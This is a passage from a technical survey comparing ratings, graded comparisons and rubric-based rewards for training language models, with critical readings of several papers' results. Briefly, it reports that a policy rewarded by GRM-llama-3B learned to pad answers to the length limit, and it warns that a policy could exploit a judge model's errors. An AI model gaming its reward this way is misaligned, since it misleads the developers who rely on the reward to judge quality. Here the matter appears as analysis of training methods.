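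The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time, well below chance. CDPO did no worse than DPO at all three settings, weighted or unweighted, which counts in its favour. Still, Whitfill and Slocum give no sample sizes or error bars for these percentages, and the two style results could come from as few as nine pairs, with six right for DPO and five for CDPO.

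The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so this means roughly 29 wins against 19, a difference that could plausibly be chance. On tests with fixed answers, the two models scored nearly the same.

Another limitation is that no labeller paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum point to findings in experimental economics that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. Overstating every price by the same factor would do no harm, but labellers may overstate more on some topics than others. This is a real risk when they price answers to strangers' questions, because they have to imagine needing the answer.

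Dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation also gives all five labellers equal influence on training, even if some care much more about good answers than others.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Studies that compare ratings with preferences usually draw them from different datasets, so a better result may just reflect better data. Wang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, avoided this by collecting both for the same pairs of answers. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Each annotator first rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

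The two kinds of judgement mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded distinctions too fine for the rating scale.

Agreement on the strength of a preference was only moderate at first, at 0.489 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which these still varied widely or averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. The increase came largely from discarding disagreement, but the filtering also improved the reward models.

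To make use of the strength of preference, they multiplied the usual loss by a number $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A mistake on a "much better" pair then counts three times as much as the same mistake on a "slightly better" pair. The table shows how often reward models with 70 billion parameters gave the better answer a higher score on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers.

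| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength, then ratings | 92.2 |
| Ratings, then comparisons derived from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the annotations. That seems right for ratings and weighted comparisons, where the gap is 0.3 points. However, the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among several saved versions of each model, which makes such small gaps hard to interpret.

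RewardBench tests only whether a reward model orders two answers to the same prompt correctly. It doesn't test whether a point means the same on different prompts, and that comparability is the main reason to want cardinal data. A tie between ratings and comparisons on this test therefore doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum.

The most accurate reward model seems to have lost part of what makes ratings useful. A model trained on helpfulness ratings normally returns scores between 0 and 4, each with a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for a 3. After the additional training on comparisons and a final adjustment, the most accurate model returned scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues note that such a score can be interpreted only alongside the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

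The comparison instructions gave the levels of preference some meaning across prompts. Annotators were to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting. This separates substance from style, but a correct answer would count as "much better" whether the other answer gave the wrong date on a birthday invitation or the wrong dose of a medicine.

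### Why converted ratings make poor comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that comparisons derived from ratings, by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one, are a poor substitute for real comparisons, though they could save a developer money. As the table shows, a reward model that had already learned from the ratings scored 93.0. Derived comparisons lowered its score to 92.9, while real comparisons raised it to 93.7.

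The difference was larger in preference tuning. They used DPO to tune Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on each kind of comparison:

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Comparisons made by annotators | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Comparisons derived from ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |

In both tests, a language model judges the answers against those of a fixed competitor. Training on comparisons derived from ratings made the model worse than it had been before. Wang and colleagues suggest that people apply different expectations when they rate answers one at a time than when they compare them. Ratings also produce no comparison when both answers get the same score. In theory, scores contain everything that a ranking does, but the scores people give on a five-point scale don't. A developer who needs fine distinctions and a measure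 of their size should therefore collect both scores and direct comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning with the combined reward model

Wang and colleagues then used their best reward model, trained on ratings and comparisons, for reinforcement learning on the same Llama model. PPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, raised it to 85.0, the highest on that test in October 2024. In their version, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Unlike GRPO, this doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so a large difference in reward has more effect on training than a small one.

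The experiment shows that a few thousand carefully judged pairs can support reinforcement learning on open-ended prompts. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ratings, because the reward model had learned from both kinds of data. In another run, PPO with a reward model trained only on ratings lowered the Arena-Hard score to 49.3, but that reward model was also built on an older Llama model, so the drop can't be attributed to the ratings alone. Language models judged all of these tests, and answers were 27% longer after REINFORCE. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score still rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so length is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

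### PrefBERT, a rating model as the reward in GRPO

Li and colleagues come closest to reinforcement learning on ratings alone. Their scoring model, PrefBERT, has only 150 million parameters. It takes a reference answer followed by the answer to be scored, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained it with a squared-error loss on about 19,000 answers scored from 1 to 5, converting each score $s$ to $(s-1)/4$.

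They then used PrefBERT as the reward in GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The prompts came from three datasets, which covered general instructions, longer writing tasks, and questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For comparison, they trained the same models with three other rewards: ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with the reference answer; BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning; and GRM-llama-3B, a reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons. They also trained a model to imitate the reference answers directly.

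GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also scored answers to 150 prompts, without seeing which model had written each answer. The table gives the results for the models with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | GPT-4's average score | Human average score | Share with a human score of 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
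| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |
| GRPO with GRM-llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| Imitation of reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13% | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained with PrefBERT and GRM-llama-3B about equally, but people strongly preferred the one trained with PrefBERT. GRM-llama-3B gave higher rewards to longer answers, so the policy trained with it learned to write until it reached the length limit. An evaluation by GPT-4 alone would have missed this problem. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an unfinished draft of the same work by Liang, Li and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers directly and ranked the verbose model far ahead of all the others.

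The human results are less clear than they look. PrefBERT's overall average is 3.36, but its averages on the three datasets are all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The researchers also ranked the answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit to those rankings gave the PrefBERT model a win rate of 17.4%, barely above the 17.1% for ROUGE-L. The models may have been identifiable even with their names hidden, because 81% of PrefBERT's answers used structured formatting, compared with 22% of ROUGE-L's.

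The comparison with GRM-llama-3B also doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because the two reward models differ in size, in the answers they were trained on and in their inputs. PrefBERT is given a reference answer of ordinary length, which may be why its policy didn't start producing very long answers. GRM-llama-3B is given the prompt but no reference.

It is doubtful that PrefBERT's training scores all came from people, although Li and colleagues describe them as human ratings. One of the two datasets that supplied them, introduced in *Prometheus 2* (2024), took its scores from an earlier collection. That collection has five answers to each instruction, apparently one for each score from 1 to 5. People who rate five answers rarely use every score exactly once, so it seems more likely that the collection's creators produced each answer to fit a score.

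Each of these scores also rates a specific criterion. The instructions in *Prometheus* (2023), which trained a judge model on the earlier collection, include the prompt, the criterion, and a description of its five levels. PrefBERT receives neither the prompt nor the criterion, so it cannot distinguish a 3 for tone from a 3 for accuracy.

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards on each prompt, so even perfectly grounded scores would have lost their common unit across prompts in this experiment. The results are therefore evidence about whether ratings can identify better answers to a single prompt, but not about whether they help a model trade off one prompt against another.

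### Preferences in 2026

Some of the latest reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks still starts from human preferences. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on 40,500 preference examples from HelpSteer3, a successor to the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, and applies them to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Annotators also wrote feedback on the answers and explained how the answers compared, and some of the reward models learn to reproduce this text as reasons for their judgements.

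*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model for stories in two stages. The model first learns from worked examples of how to judge a pair of stories, then from reinforcement learning that rewards it whenever its judgement matches the human choice. It explains its judgements in detail and provides the reward for training a story-writing model. But the reward used to train the reward model is the same whether people found one story slightly better or far better than the other.

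## Adding a few scores to many comparisons

People compare answers faster than they score them, and comparisons capture distinctions that a five-point scale misses. A developer could therefore keep collecting comparisons and add only enough scores to settle the trade-offs between prompts. Zhao and colleagues call this "perhaps the most promising workaround" to their impossibility result. By their Theorem 3.5, a method called Acceptable Range Voting keeps distortion below a constant, however many strategies the model has, if the developer asks numerical questions in proportion to $\log^2|\mathcal{S}|$.

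The theorem comes from voting theory. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections in which the organiser knows each voter's ranking of $m$ alternatives and can also ask how much the voter values a few of them. The paper counts questions *per voter*, a qualification that Theorem 3.5 leaves out. In the analogy with training, the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the alternatives, so an annotator has to answer the questions for every prompt.

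### Searching down a ranking

In the simplest method, each voter gives values for their top $\lambda$ alternatives, all other values count as 0, and the alternative with the highest total wins. The method's distortion is at most $1+(m-1)/\lambda$, which is $m$ when each voter gives only one value.

In the earlier example with three prompts, one question per prompt gives A a total of 2, B a total of 1 and C nothing, so A wins even when C is the best strategy. With two questions per prompt, the developer also learns what C is worth on every prompt and chooses correctly in both cases. But asking two of the three possible questions per prompt saves very little.

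Acceptable Range Voting spreads its questions across the ranking. Suppose an annotator has ranked 16 answers to a prompt, and the developer wants to know which are worth at least a quarter as much as the best.

1. The annotator values the top answer at 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2.
2. She values the ninth answer at 0.04. It falls below the cut-off, and so must everything ranked lower.
3. She values the fifth answer at 0.22, the seventh at 0.12 and the sixth at 0.15. The fifth is therefore the last answer above the cut-off.
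4. The developer records 0.8 for the top answer, 0.2 for the second to fifth, and 0 for the rest.
5. After repeating this for every prompt, the developer adds up the recorded values and picks the strategy with the highest total.

This took five questions instead of 16. With more cut-offs, the recorded values are closer to the true ones. If there are $k$ cut-offs, they lie at the top value divided by $m^{1/(k+1)}$, $m^{2/(k+1)}$ and so on, and each search takes about $\log_2 m$ questions. The distortion is then at most

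$$m^{1/(k+1)} + \frac{m}{m^{k/(k+1)}} = 2\,m^{1/(k+1)}$$

The first term covers the rounding, since a value between two cut-offs can be up to $m^{1/(k+1)}$ times the recorded one. The second covers the values recorded as 0, which are all small compared with the top value on the same prompt.

| Questions per voter | Order of the distortion |
|---|---|
| 1 | $m$ |
| About $\log m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
| About $k\log m$ | $m^{1/(k+1)}$ |
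| About $\log^2 m$ | Constant |

The results in the table don't assume that each voter's values add up to 1, which suits training better, since some prompts matter far more than others. Without that assumption, a rule that uses only rankings and no lottery can have unlimited distortion. A lottery based on rankings alone can achieve a distortion of about $\sqrt{m}$, which is lower than the table's figure for one question per voter, but that result assumes the values add up to 1.

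Amanatidis and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method with one question per voter can achieve distortion below order $m$, and that constant distortion takes more than about $\log m/\log\log m$ questions per voter. They conjectured that a fixed number of questions per voter would be enough for distortion of order $\sqrt{m}$. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) confirms this by showing that $\lambda$ questions per voter achieve distortion of order $m^{1/\lambda}$ for any fixed $\lambda$, so two are enough for $\sqrt{m}$.

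These results are about elections with one winner, but a model can use different strategies in different internal states. The proof for Acceptable Range Voting still works if the developer picks the model with the highest recorded total over all prompts. It only requires that the developer can use any one strategy everywhere, which is possible because a model can assign the same strategy to every state.

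### How many questions "a few" means

With base-2 logarithms and no constants, $\log^2 m$ is 100 for 1,024 strategies. For 16 strategies it is 16, so the annotator might as well score them all. The next table gives the two upper bounds for particular numbers of questions, counting one question for the top value and $\log_2 m$ for each cut-off.

| Strategies | Questions per prompt | Bound when scoring the top of the ranking | Bound when searching |
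|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 94 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 41 | 26 | 8.0 |
| 1,024 | 101 | 11 | 3.8 |

With 16 strategies, scoring the top few gives a better guarantee than the search. With 1,024, the search is better, but even after 101 questions per prompt it guarantees only about a quarter of the best achievable value. "Constant distortion" means that the loss stops growing with the number of strategies, but the constant may be large.

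InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and asking 101 questions about each prompt would produce more than three million scores. Zhao and colleagues describe the cardinal data as logarithmic in the amount of preference data, which is fair if the developer has complete rankings. Sorting 1,024 answers to one prompt takes almost 8,800 comparisons, so a hundred scores add little to that. But no developer collects such rankings. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and with so few answers, scoring them all is simplest.

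Amanatidis and colleagues point out that their guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth. The extra loss can be substantial, however. If an annotator's values can be anywhere from half to twice what they should be, the developer may choose a strategy whose total was recorded at twice its true value over one whose total was recorded at half, and lose a further factor of four. An annotator who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

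### One value per prompt

Most of the questions in the search can be yes-or-no questions about ratios. Instead of asking what the ninth answer is worth, the developer can ask whether the top answer is more than four times as good as the ninth. Amanatidis and colleagues show that one value per voter is enough if ratio questions replace the other requests for values. An annotator would state what the best answer to a prompt is worth and then answer only ratio questions.

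The ratios show how the answers to one prompt compare, and the single value shows how much that prompt matters. Only that value needs a common unit across prompts, so a developer could spend more effort on it, for example by asking an expert. However, the ratios require a meaningful zero, and the method cannot represent an answer that is worse than no answer, such as a wrong dose.

Amanatidis and colleagues can do without the single value and use only about $\log^2 m$ ratio questions if they assume that each voter's values add up to 1. In training, this assumption would give every prompt the same total value. It would therefore fix in advance how much the prompts matter relative to one another, which is what the developer needs to find out.

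### Thresholds and large numbers of prompts

Asking about several answers at once takes fewer questions, but each question can require several judgements. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), which deals with elections that have several winners, voters mark every alternative worth at least a given amount. With about $\log_2 m$ such thresholds for $m$ alternatives, the distortion is at most 8, or 4 if the rule may use a lottery. For 1,024 alternatives, that is ten questions, each covering all 1,024. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) notes that several questions about single values can supply the same information as a threshold question. An annotator who searches a ranking for the point where the value drops below a threshold makes about ten judgements, so ten thresholds take about a hundred.

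Having many prompts saves more effort. Amanatidis and colleagues mention a 2018 result by Bhaskar and colleagues, who draw thresholds at random between 0 and 1. As the number of voters grows, the distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. This works because an answer worth 0.3 passes a random threshold 30% of the time, so the share of passes estimates the average value. With 10,000 prompts, the typical error in a strategy's average would be at most 0.005, because the errors in the crude individual judgements cancel out. A developer training on thousands of prompts needs accurate averages more than accurate values for each prompt.

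Random thresholds still require a common unit. An annotator has to decide whether an invitation is worth at least 0.3 on the same scale as a medical answer, and on a scale wide enough to cover both, most invitations would fail almost every threshold. Still, yes-or-no judgements against a stated standard may be easier to give consistently than numerical scores.

All these guarantees hold even for the least favourable values. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) argues that worst-case analysis may not explain why some voting rules succeed in practice. Ordinary prompts might therefore need fewer questions than the theorems suggest.

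### Assuming that values follow an embedding

Voting theory treats every alternative as unrelated to the others, but a reward model can learn from one answer how people will judge a similar one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, build in this kind of similarity. They represent each prompt and answer by an embedding $\Phi(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers that describes the text. Each voter has a list of weights $\theta$, called a type, and values an answer at

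$$u_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)$$

Here the voters are people again, not prompts. One comparison from each person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value, provided that there are many people and that the developer can choose which answers they compare. The method picks pairs of answers whose embeddings differ in a random direction $q$, and averages the directions that people favour, counting 0 when they favour the other answer. For a person of type $\theta$, the average is

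$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q\ge 0\}\,q\big]=c_d\,\theta$$

On average, a person's choices point towards their type, so a population's choices point towards its average type. The factor $c_d$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each choice carries only a weak signal when the embedding has many dimensions. The number of people needed grows polynomially with $d$.

One comparison per person doesn't reveal how much people disagree. If half the population has type $\theta$ and the other half the opposite type, every comparison splits evenly, whatever $\theta$ is. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person would identify the whole distribution of types. One graded comparison per person, in which people report whether they prefer an answer by more than a set margin, would also identify it for almost any margin. A developer who knew the distribution could avoid an answer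 that is good on average but terrible for some users.

These results don't contradict the proof that comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts, because they rest on stronger assumptions. They assume that a person applies the same weights to every prompt, and that for any direction in the embedding the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in that direction. Some prompt must then make people choose between, say, medical accuracy and charm, and their choice determines how the two trade off on every other prompt. But if two answers with different doses have nearly the same embedding, the values can't reflect how much the difference matters.

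Ge and colleagues also give every type the same length, which puts people's preferences in a common unit by assuming they are equally strong. More data wouldn't test this assumption, because someone who cared a thousand times as much about an answer would make the same choices.

### DPO with rating gaps

None of these methods updates a language model. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add strengths to DPO. Their data contain the usual chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, along with a rating gap $g$, an estimate of how much better the chosen answer is. They measure how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen answer by

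$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The new method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), subtracts a margin that grows with the gap:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big)$$

The larger the gap, the more strongly the policy has to favour the chosen answer to achieve the same loss. For example, if $\beta_1=\beta$ and $\beta\Delta=2$, the loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 and 1.31 for a gap of 3, so training pushes harder on the second pair. A developer who trusts the ratings less can choose a larger $\beta_1$, which shrinks the margin and brings the method closer to ordinary DPO. A variant, RIPO, instead uses the squared error $\big(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g-\frac12\big)^2$, which sets a specific target for $\beta\Delta$ in each pair.

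RDPO requires a gap for every pair. Another method, ML-RDPO, doesn't, because it has separate terms for comparisons and ratings:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\frac{(g-\beta\Delta)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is DPO's loss. The second has the same form as the loss that Whitfill and Slocum used for prices, with a rating gap in place of the price. The method assumes that the errors in the gaps are normally distributed with variance $V$, so noisier ratings get less weight. With $V=1$, the combined loss is lowest at $\beta\Delta=1.23$ for a gap of 1 and at 3.05 for a gap of 3, whereas DPO's loss alone keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. The two terms can use different prompts and answers, so a developer could apply the first to a million comparisons and the second to a few thousand scored pairs. This makes ML-RDPO the closest of these methods to Zhao and colleagues' proposal.

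Viano and colleagues prove that accurate gaps let RDPO and ML-RDPO learn a good policy from less data. In the known guarantee for DPO, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $R^2e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, so doubling $R$ from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by about 218. The number grows so quickly because the worse response is rarely preferred when the difference in reward is large, and it takes many comparisons to estimate how rarely. A rating gap measures the size of the difference directly, and the new guarantees avoid the exponential growth. They also hold when the gaps contain some error.

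But the theory measures that error against the annotator's hidden reward in the Bradley–Terry model, not against what an answer is really worth. In the earlier example where only 60% of annotators chose the safe dose, the Bradley–Terry difference is about 0.4. If an expert rates the difference at 4, the theory counts 3.6 of that as error, although the expert may be the only person who understood the stakes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case where a developer would most want to add a few expert scores.

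In experiments with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, followed by ML-RDPO. Both did better than methods that use only comparisons or only ratings. These results support combining the two kinds of data, but they are weaker evidence about *human* scores. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in the version of UltraFeedback that Viano and colleagues use as their example of a dataset with reliable rating gaps, and language models also judge both tests. GPT-4 uses the same nominal scale for every prompt, but a one-point difference isn't guaranteed to represent the same gain in value on each.

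### Labels such as "much better"

Annotators often record the strength of a preference as a label, such as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", instead of a number. Weighting the loss by the label, as Wang and colleagues did, gives pairs with stronger preferences more influence on training but doesn't specify how far apart the reward model's scores for the two answers should be.

Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, does. It places cut-offs $\tau_1<\tau_2<\tau_3$ along the scale of reward differences, one for each label, and fits them together with the reward model. If $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the probability that an annotator chooses label $j$ or a stronger one for the first answer is $\sigma(\Delta r-\tau_j)$. The loss for a pair with label $j$ is

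$$-\log\big[\sigma(\Delta r-\tau_j)-\sigma(\Delta r-\tau_{j+1})\big]$$

For the strongest label, the second $\sigma$ is 0. Suppose the cut-offs are 0, 1 and 3, and the reward difference is 2. The model then predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 46%, "slightly better" 15%, and a preference for the other answer 12%. For a pair labelled "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a difference of 0.5 and rises if the reward model separates the answers further. The labels therefore give the reward a scale, which plain comparisons provide only through how often people prefer the weaker answer.

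People can supply the strengths with almost no extra work, since many annotators already provide such labels. Whether the strengths have a common unit depends on the instructions. The cut-offs are the same for every prompt, so if annotators judge each pair by the standards of its own task, the reward model will learn a different unit for each task, and the loss won't reveal it. Instructions that define "much better" by its consequences, such as preventing serious harm, would help, but the top label has no upper limit, so it still can't distinguish a large difference from an enormous one.

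### Scores for single answers

A rating gap of 1 could separate two excellent answers or two useless ones. A model should imitate both answers in the first case and avoid both in the second, but the gap alone doesn't show which case applies. Viano and colleagues motivate their work partly by this ambiguity. Scores for single answers can resolve it, and chatbot users give such scores whenever they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

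Learning from single answers is harder because DPO depends on a cancellation. With the usual penalty for drift, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a number that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears when DPO subtracts one answer's reward from another's. With only one answer, the developer needs some other way to determine the last term, which acts as the score to expect on that prompt.

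Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a second function $V(x)$ to estimate it and minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

If $V(x)$ is 5, answers with scores of 8 and 9 become more probable and answers with scores of 1 and 2 become less probable. Reward Partitioning Optimization, a later method, estimates the term directly from the observed rewards and needs no second function.

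DRO preserves the scores' unit. $V(x)$ absorbs a zero point that varies between prompts, which is harmless, but the loss doesn't rescale the differences between scores. DRO would therefore make good use of grounded scores, unlike GRPO. But Richemond and colleagues tested it on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works with inconsistent human ratings.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad. For a good answer, its loss is

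$$\lambda_D\Big[1-\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta z_0\Big)\Big]$$

where $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the starting model on average. For a bad answer, the sign inside $\sigma$ is reversed and a different weight, $\lambda_U$, replaces $\lambda_D$. The labels can come directly from users, although many of the published experiments split existing preference pairs into one good and one bad answer. KTO has no measure of strength beyond the two weights. A thumbs-up for the right dose counts as much as a thumbs-up for a charming invitation, unless the developer decides separately how much each prompt should weigh.

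## Written criteria marked by a model

A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but not why. A developer can instead have someone write a list in advance, called a rubric, of what a good answer to each prompt must contain. A judge model then checks every answer against the rubric. The policy writes many answers to each prompt during training, and the person who wrote the criteria doesn't have to read any of them.

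A verifiable reward is the simplest kind of rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when it reaches the right answer.

### One question, five criteria

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A baby this young needs to see a doctor the same day, because fever may be the only sign of a serious infection. Answer A says only this, in two sentences. Answer B is a page of sensible-looking advice on home care that ends by suggesting the parent call a doctor if the fever lasts three days.

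| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby must see a doctor today | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Advises frequent feeding | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't recommend aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **3.2** | **0.59** | **0.69** |

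The weights for the four labels are those that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $y$ as meeting criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. A scores 1.9 out of 3.2 and B scores 2.2, so training would favour B, the dangerous answer. A would score higher only if the first criterion's weight were more than 1.3.

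Gunjal and colleagues call this sum explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge takes the answer and the whole list of criteria and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a low rating to an answer that fails to send the baby to a doctor, even if it meets every other criterion. But the developer can't see how much each criterion contributed to the rating.

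### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, prepared about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote all the scientific ones, working from reference answers that stood in for expert guidance. Each rubric had 7.5 criteria on average. The models also labelled the criteria as essential or optional, and the researchers chose a numerical weight for each label.

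They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 16 answers to each prompt. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-4o-mini's plain ratings from 1 to 10, given with or without a reference answer.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than plain ratings without a reference. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Generic criteria applied to every prompt, such as "response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each prompt.

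Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether it matters who writes the rubric. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in the table used implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
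| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by the model worked about as well as those written by people, provided the model had a reference answer. Rubrics written without one beat rating answers against a reference by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues call the improvement significant. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from showing the judge or the rubric writer what a good answer looks like.

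HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also marks answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the main evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes could therefore score well. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but such mistakes are less likely to explain it because the questions have fixed answers.

### Criteria taken from people's comments

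People play a larger part in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), another NVIDIA study, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025). It starts from a dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators commented on pairs of answers to about 40,000 prompts, with up to three comments on each answer. DeepSeek V3, an open language model, turned every comment into principles, each with a yes-or-no verdict. For example, a remark that some code lacks explanatory notes becomes "includes inline comments: no".

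Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they expected more disagreement about a narrow quality such as conciseness. They required the model to quote the part of the comment that supported each verdict, and discarded principles whose quotation didn't match the comment. They also removed the 13.8% of principles that an answer had only partially met, since people mean different things by "partially".

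The strictest filter kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised something similar about the same answer. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that meant the same. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the results against the original comments, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

The filter makes the data more reliable but can remove the judgement a developer most needs. If one of three annotators notices that a medical answer gives the wrong dose, the filter discards the observation because the other two didn't mention it.

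A reward model trained on these data receives a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer fulfils the principle. The best models scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which test whether a reward model picks the better answer. The JudgeBench score was the highest on its leaderboard on 24 September 2025. Wang and colleagues report that such models can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness, so the team built a third test from human labels on qualities such as repetition and missing information.

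Wang and colleagues then used their reward model to train Qwen3-32B, an open model. They report that the trained model matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general chat benchmarks and cost less than 5% as much to run. This is good evidence that the reward is useful in practice, but the benchmarks don't test trade-offs between prompts.

### Whether a rubric score is grounded

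A written criterion gives judges something specific to look for. Gunjal and colleagues asked language models to score two versions of an answer, one approved by medical practitioners and one deliberately altered. A rubric helped models of every size score the approved version above the altered one, and it helped small models most. Rubrics are therefore a promising way to get different judges to agree, which is one of the requirements for a grounded score.

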